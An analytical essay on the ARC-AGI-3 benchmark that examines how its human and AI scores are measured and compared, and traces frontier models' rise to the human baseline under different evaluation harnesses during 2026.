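The main criticism of the headline is that it compares a pass rate for people with an efficiency score for AI. At launch, scaling01 wrote that the human 100% means only that all the levels are solvable, while the AI figure uses a completely different and "extremely skewed" scoring method.

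scaling01 also estimated what an ordinary person would get. Someone who solves 60% of the games and takes 1.5 times as many actions as the second-fastest player would score 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or 26.7%. Both inputs are guesses, and the calculation gives no credit for games that the person leaves unfinished. It also uses the launch baseline, which was harder to match. The ceiling of 64% is a more reliable figure because it comes from recorded results, but it supports the same conclusion, that an ordinary person tested like an AI system would score far below 100%.

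The Foundation's website makes this confusion easy. ARC Prize's *Task wa30*, the page for one of the public games, has a table of model performance that lists humans with a score of 100%. The models' scores in the same column are efficiency scores, as *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out in a note to its own table of official results, but the average human score in wa30 can't have been higher than 68%. The human row also has a dash instead of a number of actions, so a reader can't check what the 100% refers to.

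The ARC Prize Foundation's defence is that it always meant solvability. In April, it wrote that its "core claim" remained that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. The phrase "can solve" in the technical paper supports this defence, but the word "score" in the launch announcement doesn't. Even the April post uses 100% to mean solvability for people but efficiency for AI.

The human panel's 100% score on ARC-AGI-2 obscured when AI overtook the average tester. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post, estimates from the published results that the average participant solved at most 53% of the semi-private tasks. According to the post, two AI systems had already passed that figure, one based on GPT-5.2 and one on Gemini 3 Pro.

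The criticism is right about the wording, but measuring people and AI the same way would not have closed the gap at launch. If the Foundation had also judged AI by solvability, counting an environment as solved when at least two of ten AI runs completed it, the headline would have been something like 100% for people and 0% for AI. The best launch model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% under the April rule. A completed environment is worth at least 4% because of the cut-off at five times the human median, so the model could have finished at most seven of the 55 environments, and it probably finished none.

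### What a like-for-like comparison would report

One fair method is to score individual people with the formula used for AI. A participant in the online debate at launch proposed imagining an AI system that plays each game by copying the moves of one randomly chosen person who attempted it. The system's expected score is the average human score, which would put the AI results in context. On the public set, the system would score no more than 64% and finish about 11 of the 25 games.

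The Foundation could calculate the exact figure from its recordings, preferably giving the median and spread as well as the average. It should exclude each player's own run from the baseline used to score them. Otherwise, on a level that only two people completed, the slower one sets the baseline and automatically gets 100%.

The other fair method is to report completed levels and games for both people and AI. Courtis and colleagues give these figures alongside RHAE for several AI agents on the public set, and Banwait gives the number of levels for another. The human results can go in the same table:

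| Player | Average score | Levels completed | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World | 78.4% | 87% | 80% |
| baseline1 | 63.7% | 80% | 56% |
| Banwait's agent | 59.4% | 78% | not given |
| Human participants | at most 64% | 63% | 45% |
| OpenClaw | 5.2% | 15% | 0% |

The human figure for levels pools all runs. The other two human figures weight each game equally, so that lp85, with its 54 plays, doesn't dominate them.

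How capable an agent looks in the table depends on whether it is measured by score or by levels completed. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that the Foundation adapted to play the games, has a very low score but completed 28 of the 183 levels. baseline1, a coding agent that builds a working model of each game, has about the same score as the human ceiling but completed clearly more levels than the participants.

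Banwait's agent matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of the levels it completed, while the human participants did so on 56% to 61% of theirs. On completed levels, the agent was therefore slightly more efficient than the people who set the baseline.

The conditions were not equal, because the developers of these agents could study the public games, while the participants had never seen them. For this reason, the Foundation rejects public-set scores as a measure of progress. The semi-private set would give a fairer comparison, but human completion rates for it have not been published.

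If ten people tried each semi-private game, at least a fifth of them finished it. People who finish tend to score well, as in re86, so a rough worst-case estimate of the average human score on that set is probably not much below 20%. That is far below 100%, but about 40 times the best AI model's 0.5% at launch.

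## Whether counting actions measures efficient learning

Scoring people and AI with the same formula would make the comparison fairer, but the result would still be a count of actions. The Foundation treats this count as a measure of learning. Its argument has three premises:

1. Intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills.
2. When two players meet an environment for the first time, the one who completes it in fewer actions needed less experience to learn it.
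3. The count means the same thing for people and for machines.

If all three premises are true, a system that completes new environments in as few actions as people do is as intelligent as they are, at least in environments of this kind. ARC Prize stated the first premise in August 2025 as "Intelligence is efficiency." It stated the second in its post on GPT-6 Astra, writing that action efficiency measures "how much experience with an environment was required".

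The first premise is François Chollet's definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he wrote that many definitions may be valid and that he meant his to be useful for research. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, includes a speaker who doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Someone who holds this view can still use ARC-AGI-3 as a test of one part of intelligence, so the other two premises matter more.

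### From experience to actions

Chollet's formal definition shows what those two premises require. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the learner has already met. Priors are the useful knowledge the learner starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Everyone who completes a level in ARC-AGI-3 has reached the same required skill on the same task, so the numerator in Chollet's definition is roughly fixed. RHAE replaces experience with actions and leaves out priors, so it follows the definition only if actions track experience and the players start with similar knowledge.

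Chollet defined experience as information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner, not as a number of steps. In his example, two learners sit through the same 100-step lesson. The slow learner needs all 100 steps, but the fast one learns everything it needs in the first ten, so the last 90 don't count as experience for it. Similarly, a player who walks down an empty corridor of 20 cells takes 20 actions but learns almost nothing after the first few, while a single click may set off an animation that shows how half the level works.

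The best reply is that players in ARC-AGI-3 choose their own actions rather than follow a fixed lesson, and choosing informative actions is part of the test. In 2019, Chollet proposed something similar: letting a test-taker ask for new examples of a puzzle and scoring it by how much feedback it needed before it could reliably solve any new example. ARC-AGI-3 is less strict because a player only has to complete each level once, though the later levels partly make up for this by reusing earlier mechanics.

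### What earlier comparisons left out

Counting actions corrects a serious weakness in older comparisons between people and AI. Many of these used games for the Atari 2600 console and reported a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human score − random player's score)

Random play gets 0% and the human reference gets 100%. In Breakout, the reference scores are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a person, so an agent that scores 16.1 gets 50%.

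Choosing which humans to compare against was as awkward for Atari as for ARC-AGI-3. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) attributes the human reference scores to professional players, whereas *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls the same baseline a beginner's. On the scale set by that baseline, the median world record is about 4,400%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) reports that some researchers capped the score for each game at 100%, much as the Foundation did for each level at launch.

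The larger problem is that the normalised score measures how well an agent plays after training, not how much training it had. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) compares two agents on the same 26 games. The older agent, DQN, had a median score of 96%, and the newer one, EfficientZero, had 116%. The scores are fairly close, but DQN trained on 500 times as much game data, or about 1,000 hours of play per game instead of two. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents an agent that beat the human reference on all 57 games after 390 million frames, while its predecessor needed 78 billion.

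Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, measured the learning itself, and ARC Prize names their work as an inspiration for its scoring. They had 300 people play 90 simple video games, with 20 people on each game, and drew learning curves that show how many levels a player had won after any number of steps. They summarised each curve as

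(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who completes all five levels of a game in 500 steps scores 1 × 0.01, or 0.01. One who completes only two levels in 500 steps scores 0.4 × 0.004, or 0.0016. The formula also works for people who don't finish the game, so the human figure doesn't depend only on those who do.

Tsividis and colleagues concluded that their agent, EMPA, matched human learning efficiency, because it was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games. A conventional learning agent was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of them. RHAE is much stricter. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline scores 1% under the RHAE formula and zero in an official run. A system can therefore get a very low RHAE score even if Tsividis and colleagues would have placed it within the human range.

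### Exploring and executing in one total

Neither a learning curve nor an action count separates learning the rules from using them. In a hypothetical level with a human baseline of 40 actions, one player understands the rules after 10 actions but plans badly and needs 30 more to reach the goal. Another understands the rules after 20 actions and then takes the shortest route, which is 20 more. Both score 100%, although the first learned the rules in half as many actions.

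The Foundation can reply that it meant to measure more than rule learning. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists four components of the intelligence it wants to test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. This is a good defence of the score, but it doesn't justify the phrase "learning efficiency", because a player can raise the score by planning better without learning any faster.

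Some evidence suggests that understanding the rules is the harder part for AI. Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro screenshots of a complex level of ls20, and it used up its action budget on objects that did nothing. When he added a written explanation of the objects and rules, it finished in 6 actions. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea more widely, on 70 text-based games with hidden rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them unaided and 69 when the researchers supplied the rules but no strategy. If the same is true of ARC-AGI-3 games, differences in completion mostly reflect learning, even though the action count combines learning the rules with applying them. The Foundation could check this by giving models the rules of its private games and counting the actions they still need.

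Counting every action also discourages players from experimenting. Battleday and colleagues wanted players to set up informative situations away from the direct path to the goal, so they did not score the number of steps. Many of their games include a sandbox where players can try things without using up the level's steps. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) treats the same problem in ARC-AGI-3 as a trade-off between speed and depth, and derives an exploration budget from that trade-off.

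The level weights weaken this objection. A player who experiments freely on the first of six levels and still completes it loses less than 5 points of the environment score. What the player learns can then save actions on later levels, which count for more. Experimenting lowers the score much more when a new mechanic first appears on a late level.

### What players say while they play

Liu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the purpose of players' actions. In their study, 64 participants thought aloud as they played, with an on-screen reminder to speak after about ten seconds of silence. The researchers matched the recorded speech to the 136,876 actions in the 144 successful runs on the public games.

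The researchers first listed 354 mechanisms in the games, such as a rule that clicking a green support removes it. They added code to the games to detect when each mechanism first operated. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then used the transcripts and the recorded play to judge when each player first understood it. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and found 97 correct. They also sorted the actions by purpose, for people and for successful AI runs:

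| Purpose | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal or subgoal | 47.2% | 57.1% |
| Gathering information | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Both at once | 28.4% | 30.5% |
| None of these categories | 15.3% | 0.5% |

People made three times as many actions that served both exploration and execution as actions that only explored. One participant in cn04, for example, tried to connect some shapes to "see what happens", which could have solved the level and showed which connections work. Even with a recording of the player's thoughts, the researchers couldn't assign such actions to exploration or execution alone. Because the two often can't be separated, the Foundation's decision to add them together is more reasonable than the invented example suggests.

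The study also measured how many actions passed between a mechanism first operating and the player first recognising it correctly. The mean was 90.8 for people and 24.4 for AI models with harnesses. This delay measures learning more directly than the total number of actions does, and the models did better on it too. After recognising all the main mechanisms in a level, people took another 95.1 actions on average to complete it and the models took 49.2. People therefore took 3.7 times as many actions as the models to recognise a mechanism, but only 1.9 times as many to finish a level once they had recognised them all, so the models' low action counts probably don't come from better route planning alone.

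These averages are uncertain. The human delay may be overestimated, because people can understand something without mentioning it, whereas the models write many of their conclusions in their notes and code. The human figure covers 1,425 of the 1,825 mechanisms that could have been observed in people's runs, because the others lack a recorded trigger or recognition. The figure for completing a level after understanding it is even less certain, because only 228 of people's 1,057 completed levels qualified.

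The sample is also a poor guide to ordinary players. It leaves out everyone who didn't finish, asking players to prioritize detailed speech over speed may have changed how they played, and the 60-minute limit may have let some finish who would have run out of time in the Foundation's sessions. AI developers, meanwhile, could study the public games before building their harnesses. Liu and colleagues call their comparison descriptive for similar reasons. Their results support the view that action counts are related to learning speed, but they don't show how much faster the models learn.

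### Free thinking

RHAE does not penalise reasoning, so a model can write pages of it before each move. Banwait notes that this favours heavy computation over trial and error. The Foundation's human participants had at most 30 minutes for each environment.

By a rough calculation, people spent very little time on each move. *VISTA* gives the human baseline for all 25 public games as 17,135 actions, or about 685 per game. Someone who took that many actions in 8.1 minutes, the median time for a successful attempt, would have made one every 0.7 seconds. That median covers all the candidate games, not just the public ones, but even a player who used the full 30 minutes would have had only 2.6 seconds per action. People were often experimenting instead of reasoning through each move, which is sensible when moves aren't penalized and time is short.

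Chollet would reply that the definition concerns information, not effort. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he wrote that researchers could add efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk, but he focused on information because he considered it the most useful angle for research at the time. Thinking harder cannot reveal a hidden rule that the player has no evidence for, but it lets the player learn more from each observation, which is what he means by efficient learning.

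Counting actions works well for exploration but less well for execution. Once a model knows the rules, it can search through possible routes without using any actions, then play the shortest one. A person who understands the rules equally well has to plan in their head. In official runs, models can also keep written notes, because their entire reply carries over to the next turn, while the Foundation's participants had no scratch pad. By contrast, Battleday and colleagues told players to take their time and encouraged them to use pen and paper, and some played for more than an hour. On levels that both completed in their study, people averaged 49 steps and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46, a difference that was not statistically significant.

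The Foundation reports the cost of each run beside its score, which makes the computation visible. One of GPT-6 Astra's runs on the semi-private set cost $18,817, or roughly $342 per environment, against about $13 for a human attempt before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimated that electricity equivalent to a participant's brain activity would cost 0.6 cents per session. That figure isn't comparable to the price of a model run, which pays for much more than electricity. Still, a model can use as few actions as a person while using far more of other resources, so "as efficiently as a human" is true only of actions, the resource RHAE counts.

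### Playing to win

Neither the AI models nor the human participants in the official comparison had a clear reason to save actions. The models were prompted only to win, and the participants' bonus depended only on solving games. The count therefore reflects how many actions players happened to use, and they might have been able to win with fewer.

The same prompt can affect people and models differently, even if it tells neither of them the scoring rule. Participants were timed and offered a bonus for fast play, and pressing more keys often saves time. Models don't face that pressure. Developers also know how the ARC Prize Foundation calculates the score and can train or instruct their systems to use fewer actions, while the people who set the baseline had no chance to adapt to the rule.

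Some participants did care about their move counts. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a few reset a level after finding the solution to complete it more efficiently. They may have been following an instruction to keep actions low, which the Hacker News user remembered, but it could equally have been their own idea.

If people could halve their action counts when asked to save moves, a model that now matches the baseline on every level would score 25% against the new baseline. An experiment could settle whether they can by paying one group for each solve and another for solving in few actions. Until someone runs it, the baseline is best understood as the number of actions people took when they were trying to finish, which may be more than they needed.

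### Pictures and numbers

ARC Prize wrote of people and AI that "Neither had an informational advantage." Both received the same content, but people saw the grid as a picture, while models in the Foundation's standard set-up read it as 4,096 numbers. Much of the grid's structure, such as which cells form an object, is obvious in a picture but takes work to recover from the numbers.

The Foundation argues that perception is not what holds the models back. In a variant of the game tr87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University, although the game data came in the same format. This shows that the data contain everything a model needs, but not that the model could interpret them unaided. The harness let it write Python code to retrieve and transform past observations, and such code can handle much of the perception.

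Later experiments found that showing the grid as numbers or as an image matters a great deal for a model with few tools. *VISTA* replaced the numbers with images in the official set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.33 to 47.32. With *VISTA*'s complete harness, text and images gave similar scores. Part of the gain may come from memory instead of perception. A grid takes about 4,000 tokens (the units that a model processes) as numbers and about 308 as an image, so a model can keep many more images in memory. Banwait saw a similar effect in the first level of ls20, where Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 actions with numbers but needed only 12 to 24 with a picture. He ran the test only once, so it adds little to the *VISTA* result.

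Battleday and colleagues argue that ARC-AGI-3 mixes discovery with visual perception, and they translated five of its games into short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the semi-private set, completed all five text versions in about as many steps as people. Five games are a small sample, and a translation can make a game simpler by leaving out distractions. Still, the result suggests that the model was much better at learning rules than its official score implied.

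The Foundation's best remaining reply is that a general intelligence should cope with whatever format it receives, as people cope with unfamiliar screens. That is a fair requirement for AGI, but it makes a low score ambiguous. At launch, a score near zero could come from poor learning, poor reading of the grid or poor memory for earlier frames, and the score alone doesn't show which. A high score is easier to interpret because a system that reaches it has overcome all three problems.

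### What players already know

People also come to the test with years of experience of other games. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a platform game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door, then changed its appearance or controls without changing the shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version:

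| Version | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 minutes |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Pictures that mislead, such as dangers shown as sweets or coins | 6.1 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 minutes |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All visual clues to objects removed | about 20 minutes |

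ARC-AGI-3 removes recognisable pictures, as in the version with plain blocks. Tsividis and colleagues did the same and also gave each participant a different random set of colours. But the Foundation deliberately keeps the clues that mattered most to Dubey and colleagues' players: objects stand out, and similar things behave alike. It counts these as core knowledge, which it expects of any general intelligence. The arrow keys are harder to defend as core knowledge, since people learn the convention of pressing "up" to move up from keyboards and games.

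This objection was strongest against AI that started from nothing. In a simpler game by Dubey and colleagues, people needed about 3,000 key presses and a learning agent without prior knowledge needed about 4 million. Current language models, by contrast, have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Liu and colleagues found analogies to outside knowledge in 25.7% of the human runs and 21.8% of the successful AI runs. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one AI agent compared the game lf52 to peg solitaire. In the successful AI runs, the agents also recognised 7% to 11% of mechanisms before those mechanisms first operated, compared with 4% for people.

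Prior knowledge can therefore lower an action count without making learning faster. It can also make a player stop exploring too soon. When Dubey and colleagues had 30 people play a small game with a robot and a princess, the people went straight to the princess and missed the hidden rewards, while a player moving at random collected almost four times as much reward. If actions had been counted only until the player reached the princess, the people would have seemed far more efficient than the random player.

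Chollet recommended comparing only systems with sufficiently similar priors, because fully measuring prior knowledge would be impractical. Novel games without words or symbols bring people and models closer to this condition, but can't guarantee it. A model that matches the human baseline needs no more interaction with a new game than people do, given its prior knowledge. RHAE doesn't measure whether the model would learn as quickly as people from the same starting knowledge.

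## How AI systems reached the human baseline

AI systems went from below 1% to 100% on the RHAE scale in less than eight months. On 25 March 2026, no model scored more than 0.37% under the launch rule, or 0.50% in the figures the Foundation later gave under the April rule. On 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100.00%. All official scores since mid-April use the April rule and are for the 55 semi-private environments.

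The test conditions changed along the way. Since September the Foundation has used two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model takes only its own written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, its posts on individual models and a December news report:

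| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% (launch rule) | – |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| about 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
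| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |

The scores up to July come from the only official set-up at the time, which the Foundation had not yet named. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* identifies the set-up behind GPT-5.6 Sol's score as the Standard harness.

ARC Prize's results page doesn't list the harness for each score, so the harness for some later entries has to be inferred. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon achieved their top scores with the Provider Adapter, and that Fable 5.2 leads all models on the Standard harness with 81.2%. Any official score above that must therefore come from the Provider Adapter, including Fable 5.2's 97.72% and Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.09%. His article covers the results that the Foundation released on 4 December, when GPT-6.2 Astra's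 score was still the highest.

### From under 1% to 30%

At first, new models barely changed the scores. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, less than its predecessor Opus 4.6, though a few tutorial levels can account for a difference this small. Opus 4.8 was the first model to score above 1%.

The rise from 7.78% to 30.16% within 15 days in July was less abrupt than it looks. The results page has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5, which it dates to 9 June, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Fable-class models scored around 20%. Opus 5 might have done better with more testing. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Foundation ran ARC-AGI-3 only at High effort, not at Max, because the testing window was short. Even so, the model completed five public environments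 that no model had beaten before.

Opus 5 was also among the first models developed while the ARC-AGI-3 format was public, so its developers could have prepared for the benchmark. Guanghan Ning, who runs the private puzzle-game benchmark Witness, found that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on his games than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on games of the same genre, although his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used.

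Greg Kamradt replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also made broader gains on Witness, though smaller ones. Two games are too few to decide between these views, but the concern applies to every later model. Keeping games private prevents a developer from training on the test itself, but not on thousands of similar games. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting and says it will be discounted only "to the extent possible".

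### How "no harness" became two harnesses

In March the Foundation wrote that its official leaderboard would not use a harness. It gave every model the same prompt and no tools. The Foundation argued that a general intelligence shouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task, and that a hand-built harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it.

To support this, the Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried the harnesses on the full public set. The Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The paper concludes that success on games the researchers had seen doesn't carry over to games they hadn't. But neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games, so the example shows a harness that helped a great deal on one unseen game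 and not at all on another, which is weaker evidence against harnesses than the paper suggests.

The official set-up also needs a program to send the grids, collect the moves and control how much of the conversation the model sees. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, published on 29 July, criticised this program for dropping the model's private reasoning after each action and discarding the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters.

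A grid of 4,096 numbers with a separator after each takes at least 8,000 characters, so a model that received the grids in this form could keep at most about 20 of them within that limit. The sixth level of vc33 takes a person around 50 actions. By the end of it, such a model would no longer have the first grids, only what it had written about them in replies that were still within the limit.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 38.3% after OpenAI retained the private reasoning and used compaction to condense old messages instead of deleting them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores almost certainly come from different games. Opus 5's score is from the semi-private set, while Sol's appears to be from the public set. OpenAI said its settings had tripled the score, and 38.3% is about three times Sol's 13.33% on the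 public set but five times its 7.78% on the semi-private set.

François Chollet welcomed OpenAI's work on the question. He said that using different settings for different providers created "a potential parity issue", but he considered this acceptable if the settings and the cost were clearly reported.

In September the ARC Prize Foundation adopted both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It explained that the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. The Foundation still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

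This contradicts the wording of the March policy but not most of its reasoning. The Foundation had objected to software designed for ARC-AGI-3, whereas retained reasoning and compaction are general features for long tasks. The March paper predicted that the best ideas from harness research would be implemented behind the providers' own interfaces. A general feature can still be tuned on a particular benchmark, and OpenAI demonstrated these two on ARC-AGI-3.

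ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to state the harness for each result, but the results page lists a single unlabelled score per model. Its ARC-AGI-3 column shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, without indicating that the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared these scores without mentioning the difference. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.78% to 62.7%, still an eightfold increase in eight weeks.

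### GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. The table rounds the costs to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
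| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. The best and worst scores are 3.2 points apart, less than two environments' worth, and each comes from a single run, so the 99.9% at high effort is not evidence that high is better than max. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness, but even at max, the model scored 34 points lower than it did with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort.

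Even with reasoning effort set to none, the model's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. This is odd if the adapter helps mainly by preserving hidden reasoning, because the model should have had little to preserve. Either the setting doesn't switch hidden reasoning off completely, or most of the benefit comes from a better record of the game so far.

A similar explanation might account for why Astra, oddly, did twice as well with the Standard harness at no effort as at low effort. A model that can't think in private has to reason in its visible reply, and the Standard harness lets it carry that text forward. At low effort, the model may do part of its thinking in private and then lose it. This is speculation based on one run per setting, but the gap is about ten environments, which is a lot to attribute to chance.

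The Provider Adapter was also cheaper than the Standard harness at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort levels, there were 480 combinations, so Astra probably finished only about a third of its games with the Standard harness.

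All twelve runs exceeded the testing policy's limit of $10,000 per run, and the cheapest cost $17,332. In June the Foundation noticed that Opus 4.8 had gone over the limit, and it announced a hard maximum per game in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. If the Foundation enforced that maximum on the July models and then relaxed it for Astra, a bigger budget would explain part of the improvement. The September post doesn't mention the cap.

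### Which harness is closer to a person's situation

Participants at the test centre could remember what they had been thinking earlier in the game. For example, someone who clicked on a block expecting it to move, and then saw it vanish, knew on her next turn both what had happened and what she had expected. With the Standard harness, a model retains the expectation only if it wrote it down. The Provider Adapter is much closer to a person's situation in this respect.

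Participants had no scratch pad, but the Standard harness lets the model keep one. In s5i5, a game in which the player extends and retracts coloured parts, Astra used it to write plans in a shorthand it had invented, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In wa30, it logged the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. A person playing from memory at about one move per second can't keep records like these.

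The Provider Adapter doesn't remove that advantage, since a conversation stored as text is more exact than human memory. The adapter also makes the model harder to observe, because the Foundation can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves. The Foundation enables no tools in official runs unless it says so, but it concedes in its paper that a model might use its own tools behind the provider's interface, where outsiders can't see them.

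Neither harness reproduces human conditions, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. Losing one's train of thought after every move is a severe disadvantage in a game about working out rules, while people can partly make up for not having a scratch pad by looking at the screen. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, which is the Foundation's main reason for keeping it.

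ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run code. In the maze game tu93, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize says such results measure the model and its tools together, because its human participants had no code interpreter.

### A failed prediction about efficiency

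At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. On a level with a baseline of 40 actions, a 51.7% reduction would mean using about 19. These figures come from the run that scored 98.6%, not the one that scored 99.9%.

By comparison, when the Foundation's participants completed a level of a public game, they matched or beat the baseline 56% to 61% of the time. Astra was far more consistent than these participants, whose runs set the baseline, even though the baseline is assembled level by level and so leaves out each player's worst performances. However, ARC Prize compared Astra only with the median finisher. It hasn't published a comparison with the best first run on each level, so it is unclear whether Astra beat the most efficient participants.

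Before the launch, the Foundation predicted that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, because a system that managed to finish a game would still need many more actions than people to explore it. In September it wrote that this remains true of brute-force methods but not of frontier models, which show "a more binary-like pattern". They either fail to understand a game or, once they grasp its mechanics, generally play within the range of human efficiency. Opus 5 had already shown this pattern in July, when it played four of its five newly completed public games at or above human level.

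The Foundation's cut-off probably exaggerates the pattern, because a model that understands a game but needs more than five times the median human number of actions on a level counts as not finishing. But a model could still finish with several times as many actions as people take, and Astra usually needed fewer than they did. In the think-aloud study by Liu and colleagues, successful AI runs also needed fewer actions than people to recognise a game's mechanisms.

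ARC Prize says Astra's results reinforce the case for measuring efficiency as well as completion. A completion rate couldn't have shown that the model needed less interaction than people did. But if frontier models that finish a game nearly always finish it efficiently, ranking them by levels completed would give almost the same order as ranking them by RHAE. The efficiency score is now most useful for systems that rely on trial and error, such as StochasticGoose, the winner of the 2025 preview competition.

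### Earlier perfect scores on the public games

Outside developers' scores on the public games reached the top of the scale before any official score did. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists an agent called Retrodict at 99.9%, dated 19 July, and another called Tycho at 100.0%, dated 29 July. Retrodict, whose run cost $654, has the model check each suspected rule against everything recorded so far before it takes another action.

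The Foundation keeps these results apart because developers can study the public games while they build their agents, and because it doesn't verify the scores. Developers also choose their own procedures. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran every game once, used another model to repeat those that scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each. They disclose this, but an official evaluation uses a single run.

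In March the Foundation also warned that the public games were easier than the private ones. In its current testing policy, it says the public set is harder than the semi-private set, without explaining the change. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games in July, which is consistent with the March warning. Later models may have done better on the semi-private games, but that would not show which set is harder for people. The change makes any estimate of human performance on the private games less certain, and human completion rates for those games would be the best way to resolve that uncertainty.

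### What a score at the ceiling leaves open

The scores of Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra with the Provider Adapter are within 2.3 points of each other. One semi-private environment is worth 1.8 points and each model had one run, so these results can't show which model learns best. Because level scores are capped, they also don't show how far each model is ahead of the baseline. The Foundation could still distinguish the models by publishing action counts for the other two, as it has for Astra.

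The choice of harness can change which model ranks higher. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 100.00% to 97.72% with the Provider Adapter, but trails it by 70.3% to 81.2% with the Standard harness. The benchmark therefore still separates leading models when they have to manage their own notes. It also separates smaller models from leading ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November.

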